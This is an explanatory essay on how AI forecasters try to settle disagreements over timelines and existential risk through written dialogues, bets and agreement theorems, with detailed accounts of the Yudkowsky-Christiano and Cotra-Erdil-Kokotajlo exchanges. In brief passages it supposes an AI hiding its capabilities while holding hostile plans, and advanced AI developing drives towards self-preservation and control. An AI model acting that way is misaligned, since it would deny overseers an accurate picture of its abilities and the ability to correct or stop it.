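# Public dialogue and bets as ways of resolving disagreements about AI forecasts

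## What is disputed and why discussion might settle it

Even people who have worked on artificial intelligence (AI) for years disagree widely about when machines will match humans at most intellectual work, and about how likely such machines are to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some of them have tried to settle the dispute with each other through long written dialogues, joint statements and bets. They have also searched for the crux, a question whose answer would change what one or both sides believe about the main dispute.

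An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. Most forecasters assign probabilities to a range of years but quote only the median, the date they think is as likely to be too early as too late. A group's median forecast is the middle answer among its members.

### The spread of forecasts in 2026

The later dates come mostly from an ongoing survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers that AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters gave in April and May 2026. Superforecasters are generalists who were unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that their accuracy held up over several years, though on questions about geopolitics rather than AI.

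The earlier dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating coding to beating the best humans at every cognitive task in about a year. The group's forecasts begin with a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The group shortened its timelines slightly again in August. Sentinel, a team that publishes forecasts on world events, is somewhere between the two camps.

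| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | More than half the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| Superforecasters, same panel | The same | The same (80% likely) | Median 2047 |
| Sentinel | Superintelligence: AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | No government or self-imposed slowdown, no catastrophe | 2028 to 2050, middle value 2039 |
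| Kokotajlo, April, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Not clearly stated | Median mid-2028 |
| Brendan Halstead, August, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

A good part of this apparent gap of some twenty years comes from a difference between the questions. The Automated Coder concerns one occupation inside the companies that build AI. The panel's AGI is a commercial system that can work in every mainly non-physical occupation. In each one, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Panelists also had to predict when most of their colleagues would agree that such a system exists, which could be a while after it does.

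The forecasts also assume different conditions. The median expert's answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 outright (half of 80%), though combining two medians this way is rough. The AI Futures authors now make their forecasts assuming that only technical difficulty slows the work. Before August, they had not been clear about whether their dates allowed for government intervention, and some of them had assumed there would be none.

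When the host of AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) asked why the scenario put superhuman AI in 2027, Lifland first asked what "superhuman" meant, because the answer depends on the milestone. He added that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that this median had moved later by publication. The rest of the team thought 2027 was one of the most likely single years, which is a weaker claim than calling it the median.

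Getting the definition right is hard. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the one on Metaculus, a forecasting site, is both too strict and too loose. It includes robotics, which could delay the date until long after AI can do remote office work. It also leaves out long projects and new scientific insight, so a system could meet the definition and still be useless for most remote jobs. Even the Forecasting Research Institute gives a different definition in a footnote than in its main text, setting the bar at "top human performance" and dropping the cost limit. Forecasters address such problems through operationalisation, which means rewording a vague claim as a question with a date and a test that decides the answer. Resolution means deciding the answer to that question under rules fixed in advance.

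Better definitions would not close the gap, though. AI Futures also forecasts the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which requires more ability than the panel's AGI. Allowing for AI speeding up chip research, Halstead thinks this is quite unlikely to take more than five years after the Automated Coder. He gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, so he should think top-expert AI more likely than not by about 2035. The median expert's answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

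The forecasters disagree less about the next few years than one might guess. METR, a research organisation, rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take human experts. The panel's median expert gives even odds that some system will complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster gives even odds by 2028. So the people whose AGI forecasts are around 2050 still expect continued progress, but they seem to doubt that success on such tasks will carry over quickly to every office job.

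Experts disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Field's survey of 111 AI experts found two clusters of belief. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that operators can switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the risks. Experts in the other cluster expect advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. When beliefs cluster like this, an argument about one of them is unlikely to change the others.

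### Methods of engaging an opponent, and what can come of them

In a debate before an audience, speakers address the listeners and can do very well without changing their opponent's mind. When two forecasters hold a dialogue, each wants to know why the other chose their probability, and updating (changing a stated probability in response to an argument or new evidence) is a respectable outcome. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents jointly design questions or tests meant to decide between their views, as people worried about AI risk and people sceptical of it did in 2023. To make a bet, the parties need only agree on the terms, the odds and how the bet will be resolved. The odds give some idea of how confident each party is.

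Public dialogue and bets might have several results. The two sides might agree, keep their positions but understand more clearly why they differ, or produce a test that later shows who was right. The audience might also end up better informed, whatever the outcome for the speakers. People who praise a "productive" exchange often fail to distinguish these results. A bet can show who was right without either party learning why the other disagreed, and two people can agree on a number that turns out to be badly wrong.

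The expert panel provides a small example of forecasts converging. The Institute asked twice, nine months apart, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them fell by about half. Because this convergence happened in a survey, it isn't evidence that argument caused it, and nobody can yet say whether either group has become more accurate.

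People who disagree also often update without converging much, because they read the same news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters. Only one of them moved his date earlier in 2025, but everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. If everyone in a dispute shifts by two years in the same direction, they have learned something but still disagree by the same amount.

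### Aumann's theorem

There is a mathematical reason to expect more than this from discussion. The economist Robert Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that under certain assumptions two people cannot knowingly hold different probabilities for the same event. The assumptions are:

- They have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities to everything if neither had seen any evidence.
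- They are rational, in the sense that they revise those probabilities by the rules of probability theory, and each can count on the other to do so.
- Their current probabilities are common knowledge. Each knows the other's number, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

They may have seen entirely different evidence.

The proof starts with two people, Ana and Ben, and the set of possibilities that is common knowledge between them. Ana's evidence divides this set into pieces, and she knows which piece she is in. Since her probability for the event is common knowledge, it must be the same in every piece. The event's probability across the whole set is an average over the pieces, so it equals Ana's probability. Ben's evidence divides the same set differently, but the same reasoning applies to him. Because they share a prior, the event has only one probability across the whole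 set, so Ana's and Ben's probabilities are equal.

An example with odds shows what the theorem amounts to in practice. Ana and Ben both start at 50% on some claim, say that AI will pass a certain test by 2030. Ana finds evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. Ben independently finds evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is false, so his odds go to 1:2, or 33%. Now they tell each other their numbers and nothing else. Ana knows where Ben started, so she can work out from his 33% that his evidence runs 2 to 1 against. She multiplies:

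$$\frac{4}{1}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{2}{1}$$

Odds of 2:1 are 67%. Ben does the same sum and also gets 67%. Splitting the difference between 80 and 33 would have given 57%, which is simply the wrong answer here, because Ana's evidence is stronger than Ben's. (The sum also depends on the two pieces of evidence being independent. If Ana and Ben had partly relied on the same article, multiplying would count it twice.)

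Suppose instead that Ben had started at 10%. His own evidence would move his odds from 1:9 to 1:18, or about 5%. After a full exchange of evidence, Ana would again be at 67%, and Ben would be at 18% (odds of 2:9). They would still be about 49 points apart despite sharing all the evidence. Ana's odds would be nine times Ben's, the same ratio as before either had seen any evidence.

The problem is worse if Ana wrongly believes that Ben started at 50% like her. She then reads his 5% as evidence of 18 to 1 against, adjusts her own odds by that factor, and comes down to 18%. Ben is now at 18% too. They agree, but only because Ana mistook his starting point for evidence.

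Aumann's theorem describes an end state, and *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed how people could reach it. If two people share a prior and their possible evidence is finite, they will arrive at the same probability by taking turns stating their probabilities and revising each time. From the outside, the process can look like deadlock, as one of Aumann's examples shows. Four possibilities, numbered 1 to 4, are equally likely, and a claim is true in 1 and 4. Ana can tell only whether the actual one is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. Ben can tell only whether it is 4. The actual one is 1.

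Ana cannot separate 1 from 2, so her probability is 50%. Ben cannot separate 1, 2 and 3, so his is 33%. Each can work out the other's number in advance, but they still differ because the numbers are not common knowledge. As far as Ben knows, the truth could be 3, in which case Ana could not tell whether his probability was 33% or 100%. They then state their probabilities in turn. Ana says 50%, and Ben learns nothing because she would have said it whatever the truth was. Ben says 33%, which rules out 4 for both of them. Ana says 50% again. This time Ben learns that the truth is not 3, because if it were, she would have worked that out and said 0%. He therefore moves to 50%.

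An observer would have seen Ana repeat herself and Ben give in. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that the deadlock can last for any number of rounds before the two suddenly agree. They also found that the agreed number need not be the one people would reach by sharing all their evidence, although in their model such cases are rare. Four decades later, their *Rational Dialogues* (2023) showed that an outsider who has only the transcript of a finite exchange of probabilities can never prove that the speakers were irrational, unless one of them claims complete certainty and the other fails to agree at once. So a stalemate in a published dialogue doesn't prove that anyone was being unreasonable. The result is only a weak defence of the speakers, though, because the proof works by inventing whatever hidden evidence would make the transcript rational.

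### Why people still disagree

Aumann himself had doubts about the common prior assumption. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily" about probabilities, which might count as evidence against the assumption. He did not think it conclusive, because people may also suspect each other of systematic bias in handling evidence.

Saying "we just have different priors" is the easiest way out of the theorem, and the economist Robin Hanson has tried to block it. A prior has to come from somewhere, such as genes, upbringing or professional training. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, imagines two astronomers who have the same data and disagree about whether the universe is finite. If they put this down to different priors, each must hold that his own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in circumstances where a finite universe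 really was more likely, and that the other's prior has no such link to the facts. But inheritance does not hand out optimism or pessimism according to the size of the universe. Formally, Hanson imagines what a person would have believed before knowing who would get which prior, and requires those beliefs to fit the prior the person ended up with:

$$q_i(E \mid p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N) = p_i(E)$$

Here $p_i$ is person $i$'s prior, $q_i$ is that person's belief before the priors were assigned, and $E$ is any event. The right-hand side contains only the person's own prior, so once I know mine, learning yours gives me no further information about the world. That is a strange thing to believe unless I think my prior has a special origin.

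Ben can therefore stay at 18% only if he thinks something made his 10% a better starting point than Ana's 50%. He might, for example, have studied how often confident predictions about technology fail, but that would be evidence he could share with Ana.

Hanson's *Rationality Requires Common Priors* also gives a test that anyone can apply. Suppose Ana tells Ben that she expects his next estimate to be lower than hers. If they are rational and share a prior, Ben will correct for the warning, and Ana will no longer be able to predict whether his estimate will be higher or lower than hers. People regularly fail this test, both in laboratories and outside them. Hanson's argument depends on a condition about what a person would have believed before having any actual beliefs, and not everyone accepts it. Even for those who do, the argument shows only that a lasting disagreement is hard to justify.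 It doesn't settle whether Ana or Ben should change their estimate, or by how much.

Another reply is that a probability alone carries too little information. Aumann also gives an example of this, in which two people each toss the same coin without knowing its bias. One gets three heads in four tosses and puts the chance of heads next time at two thirds, while the other gets one head in four and puts it at one third. They would have reached the same two numbers if each had tossed the coin only once, with one getting heads and the other tails, so someone who hears "one third" cannot tell how much evidence it rests on. Ideal reasoners could work this out by repeatedly exchanging updated estimates, and ordinary people would describe their tosses. But much of what someone who forecasts AI knows is hard to describe, because it consists of impressions built up over years of using the systems and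 watching earlier predictions fail. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, observe that disagreements often persist after everyone has heard the facts that are easy to communicate.

People sometimes change their estimates because of a judgement that nobody has fully explained. In its August update, the AI Futures Project estimated how fast AI's speed-up of programmers' work was growing. Surveys of employees at the AI company Anthropic gave a doubling time of about three and a half months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had a "subjective sense" that the true figure was longer. He trusts them, and might not have made the same adjustment for a critic of his scenario.

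### How far to move towards an equal

Philosophers have argued over a simpler version of the problem, in which the people who disagree already share the evidence. They ask how much two epistemic peers who disagree should each revise their views. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, defines epistemic peers on a question as people who are equals in general intellectual virtues, such as intelligence and thoroughness, and in their exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments.

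The philosopher Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that peers who disagree should give each other's conclusions the same weight as their own. In the version that Weatherson (2013) discusses in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, this means moving halfway to the peer's probability. The view looks obvious in simple cases. If two people with equally good eyes stand side by side at the end of a close horse race and see different winners, neither should be confident. Elga also argues that rejecting the view leads to absurdity. If Ana favoured her own view whenever she and Ben differed, then after enough disagreements she could conclude that she was the better judge by assuming that Ben had made most of the mistakes, without ever checking who was right.

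Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, names David Christensen as another philosopher with considerable sympathy for "splitting the difference", but rejects the policy himself. He argues that the original evidence still counts after the disagreement comes to light, and that what a person should believe depends on all the evidence, including the peer's opinion. If Ana has read the evidence correctly and Ben has misread it, she has better grounds for her number than he has for his, and a rule that moves both to the midpoint ignores this. But Ben also thinks he read it correctly. Weatherson raises a problem for the equal weight view, which is that some of the philosophers who reject it are peers of those who hold it, so anyone who holds it must become less confident in it.

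Many opponents in the AI dispute may not be peers in Kelly's sense. In Field's survey, a third of the experts had at most heard of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. The safety researchers, in turn, knew less than the others about some of the harder parts of machine learning. The sample is small (about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied), and most of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Still, if each side knows things the other doesn't, most of these disputes resemble the case of Ana and Ben, who have separate pieces of evidence, more than the horse race. Opponents can then learn a good deal from each other before they need a rule for splitting the difference.

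## Written dialogues between forecasters

In a written dialogue, forecasters type their replies to each other, usually over a few hours, and publish the transcript. They start by giving their forecasts for the same question. Then one of them, or a moderator, suggests why their forecasts differ, and the others say whether they agree. They test the suggestion by asking what each person's view would have led them to predict about past technologies, or what each would conclude if some future event happened. Someone sums up, the participants correct the summary, and readers comment underneath, sometimes years later.

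Few exchanges complete all of these steps. The most famous one, in 2021, skipped the first, and the two sides spent much of their time finding out what each predicted.

### Gradual or abrupt

The dispute over whether AI will transform the world gradually or abruptly goes back to 2008, when thousands of blog readers watched Robin Hanson debate Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected AI to transform the economy over decades, with each invention making the next one possible, as in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky thought that AIs of roughly human ability would become vastly superhuman within a few hours to a few years. Hanson also expected the first such AIs to be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since progressed much faster than brain uploading, so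 his version of the gradual view now gets less attention. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, presented a new version in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, though he put the chance of an abrupt change at about one in three.

Christiano defines his version as a prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. "Complete" means that the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling starts. This condition is needed because a year in which output doubles normally lies inside a four-year period in which it also at least doubles.

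If Christiano is right, people will have some years of unmistakable warning in which to test weaker systems and get governments involved. If Yudkowsky is right, transformative AI will arrive while conventional opinion still holds that it is decades away, and the safety work has to be ready by then.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a long reply to Christiano's essay, and the two then argued in a chat channel over several days. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and a few others joined in.

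Yudkowsky thought world output was the wrong thing to look at. He expected regulators to keep most useful AI out of the economy, so AI might destroy the world before people could buy self-driving cars. An AI with hostile plans might also hide how capable it was. Either way, output could grow at its usual rate until everyone was dead. He also denied that the underlying progress had to be smooth. In a nuclear pile, a chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average and runs away if it produces 1.001, and he expected self-improving AI to have a similar threshold.

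Christiano's main argument was that inventors can nearly always build a slightly worse version of an impressive technology a bit earlier, and that the worse version is still worth having. He therefore expected that before AI became excellent at improving AI, it would be mediocre at it and already speeding up the field.

### Arguing from history

Both men then tested their views against past cases. Yudkowsky's favourite was the step from chimpanzees to humans. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimps with little effect, then roughly quadrupled again between chimps and humans, who built spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimps for skill with technology, so easy improvements could have gone unused for a long time. AI companies, he argued, are trying to make their systems useful and would pick up such improvements along the way.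 Yudkowsky accepted that this should change the shape of the progress curve somewhat, but still took the human case as proof that a small change in design can open up a huge range of abilities. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sides with Christiano on the comparison, and I find it hard to see how a single example in which nobody was trying to produce the result could count for much.

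Yudkowsky and Christiano got further with the board game Go, because they had numbers to discuss. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind's program AlphaGo had come as a shock. Christiano answered that Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year since 1980, and that DeepMind's programs had ended up five or six years ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen the unit in hindsight to make the graph look smooth, but Christiano pointed out that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Christiano then recalculated using Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, and eventually settled on about ten years ahead, which he agreed was a lot more than five. This is the clearest case in the exchange of someone changing a number, but it did not change his larger view. He explained the jump by saying that hardly anyone had spent serious money on Go before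 DeepMind did, whereas companies would be spending enormous sums on AI by the time it mattered.

The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was consistent with both Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views of technological progress. In Yudkowsky's view, earlier machines didn't fly, this one did, and nobody could have predicted the date by studying the travel industry. Cotra explained that Christiano would say aeroplanes needed decades of investment after that flight before they changed how people travelled, and that AI has already had the equivalent of its first flight and is now in its decades of investment. They agreed on the history of aviation but disagreed about which event in the history of AI corresponds to the 1903 flight.

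Even a past forecast could support both sides. Yudkowsky remembered the roboticist Hans Moravec predicting human-level AI for about 2010, while Christiano thought Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* had said about 2030. Yudkowsky then found the passage, which contained both dates. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough computing power for a humanlike mind before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. In 2023, Cotra still thought Moravec's forecast was looking very good. Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch, had heard only about the 2010 date, and objected that if AI arrived in 2037, Moravec would have underestimated the time it would take by a factor of two.

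Forecasters call this kind of argument "reference class tennis". Each player answers one comparison with another, and there are always more comparisons.

### The search for a prediction they disagreed on

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had vindicated him without having said beforehand what he expected. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says betting was difficult because Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, so no one could tell the two forecasts apart while there was still time to settle a bet.

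Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to bet on Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Christiano thought it might soon earn up to $10 million a year and then double its income annually. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and every programmer adopted it. He was willing to bet on "literally anything else" than Christiano's forecast, but Christiano wanted a single figure that one of them would bet above and the other below. Yudkowsky couldn't name one because his view didn't imply a specific figure.

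Yudkowsky also worried that he and Christiano would both claim credit for predicting the same trend. If he pointed out that AI was taking less and less time to go from matching humans at a task to far surpassing them, he expected Christiano to agree and extrapolate the trend. Cotra suggested picking a basket of performance measures and betting on how many would depart from their trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky liked the principle but doubted that they could agree on the terms.

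A year of 10% growth in world output, if clearly caused by AI, would have partly convinced Yudkowsky that Christiano's future was arriving. Neither could name a similar sign of Yudkowsky's future that would appear early enough to be useful. Three months later, they found a question about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad on which their odds differed, but it was only loosely related to their original disagreement.

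Neither man persuaded the other in the chat, but it produced one sharp statement of their disagreement and helped them understand each other somewhat better. Both accepted that an AI that would need two years to improve itself to superhuman levels will exist before one that could do it in two hours. Christiano thought the slower AI would come years earlier. Yudkowsky thought the gap might be shorter, in which case the faster AI would overtake the slower one while it was still improving itself. Christiano also said he had thought Yudkowsky expected products that suddenly earned fortunes, but now saw that Yudkowsky expected regulation and general sluggishness to prevent them.

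Some readers moved towards Yudkowsky's view. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that forecasters on Metaculus gave Christiano's four-year doubling a 69% chance, about 4% lower than before the debate. In a survey by a reader, Rafael Harth, the median answer rose from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly with Christiano) to 9 (strongly with Yudkowsky). The Metaculus forecasters therefore still thought Christiano's prediction likely, while the median survey respondent leaned towards Yudkowsky. Neither measure had a comparison group that hadn't followed the debate, and the 4% shift on Metaculus could easily have had other causes.

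### The 2023 dialogue on timelines

Two years later, in November 2023, *AI Timelines* presented a three-hour written conversation between Cotra, Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, moderated. The three participants had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject. Habryka began by asking when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote, whether or not employers had replaced anyone. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

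He also asked when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as in 2023. Erdil distrusts arguments that lead to wild conclusions, such as a thousandfold increase in energy use. Kokotajlo thought this distrust was a worse guide than building models and arguing about them. They couldn't see how to make progress on this disagreement, so they agreed to focus on the question about jobs.

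Habryka then asked each of them which of their own beliefs the others would most reject. For Cotra, Kokotajlo named his estimate of the computing power needed to train a transformative system. Both of them forecast AI by estimating that amount and when companies would have it, but his estimate was lower than hers by a factor of hundreds or more. He gave less weight than Cotra to comparisons with the human brain, and he doubted that AI needed long, expensive training on tasks that take weeks or months. He thought many short tasks and a few long ones should be enough.

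Cotra replied that she now mostly agreed. They had disagreed on the point in 2020, but she had since changed her mind, so it could no longer explain the gap between their forecasts. If Kokotajlo had not asked, he might have gone on arguing against a position she had given up.

Cotra gave two reasons of her own. Language models were bad at learning something new from a few examples, and they tended to fail when a situation was strange or someone was trying to trick them. People can run companies with brains that evolved for hunting on the savannah, but GPT-4 could do nothing comparable. Kokotajlo answered that AI agents didn't need to avoid mistakes as long as they could notice and recover from them, and that GPT-4 was already good at coding. Cotra thought the two weaknesses would slow progress but not stop it, and that when the question is whether something will take four years or longer,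 almost every uncertainty is a reason to expect longer. Kokotajlo felt that they agreed "qualitatively but disagree quantitatively", and Cotra thought so too.

Both had been wrong about products. Cotra had expected the useful applications of 2023 to arrive in 2021, and Kokotajlo admitted that he had expected AI companies to pursue the quickest route to AGI more energetically than they had. But he thought this error meant a delay of a few years at most. He argued that it takes a long time to make a product reliable enough for ordinary customers, and that an AI company could use a rough version internally long before then. Cotra expected even internal use to come more slowly. Kokotajlo believed that his part of OpenAI could go about ten times faster with remote AI engineers that worked at ten times human speed. Cotra thought that ten times was a lot, and that the first systems to look like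 engineers would fall well short of it.

Habryka wondered whether money explained the whole disagreement. Companies could still scale up quickly by spending more on existing chips, but within a few years they would need new factories, and progress would slow. Someone who expects AGI before that point will have a very early median, and someone who expects to just miss it will have a much later one. Cotra put the chance of automating the remote jobs before then at about 25%, and Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. The slowdown explains how this modest difference in opinion produced medians nine years apart, but not why they differed in the first place. As Kokotajlo pointed out, whether the spending would be enough depended on everything they had just been discussing.

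Cotra said that going from 25% to 50% takes only one "bit" of evidence, a single doubling, and that it is very hard to argue about whether someone has seen that bit. In odds, the step is from 1:3 to 1:1, so the evidence would have to be three times as likely if Kokotajlo was right as if he was wrong. That is still little evidence, and unspoken impressions could easily account for it.

Cotra also felt that Kokotajlo's timeline left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil felt the same about Cotra's timeline. Kokotajlo replied that the law is about plans, and that people don't take decades of steady improvement in computer chips and halve the slope to be safe. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, and had already doubled the wait to get to 2027. Erdil preferred to multiply the expected wait by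 default, and thought that adding a few years instead needed a special justification.

### Erdil's slow decade

Erdil's disagreement with Cotra was easier to locate. He said he would give roughly her forecast if he were certain that the computing-power approach was right. But he gave only a 50% chance that, in thirty years, he would find that the best model of this kind had captured most of what mattered. If it hadn't, he saw no clear path to AGI and would expect a long wait. This pushes his median back. Cotra's forecast reaches 50% after 13 years, so at half weight it contributes only about 25 percentage points by then, and the other half of Erdil's probability adds little for decades.

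Cotra thought 50% was too low for such a broad idea, because "more computing power will help" covers many routes to AGI and had served past forecasters better than anything else. Erdil replied that he could easily be missing something important even if he couldn't name it, and that he trusted his own reasoning less than the others seemed to trust theirs. The dialogue did not resolve this disagreement.

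When asked to describe the future he considered typical, Erdil imagined companies scaling up for another five to ten years before supply problems slowed them down. AI might win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad within five years. Within ten, individual AI companies might each earn about $30 billion a year, and the industry would look much like the tech industry of 2023, valuable but not transforming the economy. The systems would still lose track of long tasks, fail to debug complicated code and have odd gaps in their abilities. Engineers would gradually fix these problems, and AI would take over more work until it surpassed people at everything.

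Kokotajlo asked why the gradual part should take thirty years rather than three or three hundred. Erdil said his median simply expressed the odds at which he would bet. He gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years. Cotra found Erdil's future plausible. She put 15% on a future that slow or slower, and 25% on Kokotajlo's future or something faster.

The three came closest to a common test when they discussed transfer, the ability to carry learning over to something very different. Erdil said he would move substantially towards the others if, in 2025, an AI trained only on other kinds of video game became decent at a first-person shooter after an hour of play. That result would also move Cotra towards Kokotajlo, although she thought AI could transform research without such transfer if it was trained specifically for research. Kokotajlo didn't regard transfer as a crux,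 so continued failure would have done little to change his view.

### An imagined future, stage by stage

Near the end of the dialogue, Kokotajlo wrote a story in which superintelligent AI arrives in late 2026. He asked the other participants how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 if they saw each stage of the story happen.

| Stage, with its date in the story | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
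| Start (late 2023) | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A model better than GPT-4 that can use a computer (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. The model becomes a popular general assistant (late 2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A bigger model plays new games decently at the first try (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions treat AI as a co-worker; researchers at AI companies reportedly work twice as fast (late 2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
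| 5. AI does basically all the research at its parent company (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligence (late 2026) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The answers suggest that evidence for Kokotajlo's view would at first have widened his disagreement with Erdil. They start 44 points apart, are 60 points apart at stage 4, and converge only at stage 5. The gap grows at first because Kokotajlo takes each success as a sign that the rest will follow, and Erdil doesn't.

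Even that agreement was partly a misunderstanding. Cotra was surprised that Erdil had jumped from 30% to 95%, since an AI might be able to do research but not everything else. Erdil had read "all the work" as including everything needed to run an AI company, which in his view nearly amounts to AGI. If the AI could only do the research, he might hardly change his forecast. This exchange, in the last minutes of the conversation, shows how much a conditional forecast can depend on one ambiguous phrase.

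The three forecasters approved Habryka's summary and left without giving new medians. They understood more clearly where Erdil differed, but that gave no one a reason to think he was right. They probably already knew each other's dates well enough that they learned nothing new from hearing them again.

Kokotajlo and Erdil later found a more personal test over dinner. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't code, had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. By his account, he expected AI assistants to be able to implement most of them within four years, while Erdil thought they probably wouldn't be able to within fifteen. Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view if it happened within four years, and Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's if it didn't.

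### What they have forecast since

In early 2025 the participants reviewed the dialogue in posts under the transcript. Erdil's median had dropped from 40 years to about 30, or roughly 2055. AI companies' revenue had struck him most. A cut of a half or two thirds would have been closer to the size of his errors on revenue and mathematics, but he made a smaller one because AI's ability to stay coherent and act independently over long tasks had improved about as fast as he expected.

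Cotra said her timelines had become substantially shorter but didn't give a year. Around the time of the dialogue, she had begun funding tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected agents to master these tasks in two to three years, but they looked likely to do it in half that time. However, she still had no AI assistant that could reliably book her a flight, which she had expected to see first. She told Kokotajlo that if both had happened, her forecast would have been the same as his. She also said she now deferred heavily to Ryan Greenblatt and other researchers who used the newest systems every day.

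Kokotajlo's views had hardly changed. AI had done better than he expected on important tests, but companies had been slower to release large new models, and his median for AGI was still 2027. That median has since moved later and then partly back. His April 2026 median of mid-2028 was for the Automated Coder, a narrower milestone than being able to automate 99% of remote jobs, so his date for that has probably moved more than a year later since the dialogue.

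Between late 2023 and early 2025, the gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts shrank from 36 years to about 28. Neither credited the dialogue. Erdil cited only what AI had done, and so did Cotra, apart from her deference to people who hadn't taken part. Greenblatt, who had read the dialogue, said he had moved towards Kokotajlo's position and was now halfway between it and Cotra's. He also cited test results, and he took OpenAI's o1 and o3 models as a sign that companies could get much further with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The dialogue may have helped these people decide what to watch for, but that is a guess.

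Kokotajlo has since run the stage-by-stage exercise with other people several times. Participants told him that writing down the future they thought most likely was more useful than discussing it afterwards, and later versions mostly dropped the discussion. Greenblatt thought the exercise might be the most important thing to come out of the dialogue, but he wasn't sure how many people had changed their minds because of it.

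### The scenarios and the events

Greenblatt's review compared the imagined futures with what had happened by early 2025. Progress in Erdil's was much too slow. OpenAI had revenue of $4 billion in 2024, and at the industry's usual growth rate it would reach about $30 billion in 2026, seven years earlier than Erdil had imagined. A gold medal at the Olympiad looked likely that same year. OpenAI's annualised revenue has since passed Erdil's figure. The Business Times (2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, reported that it was above US$40 billion in August 2026.

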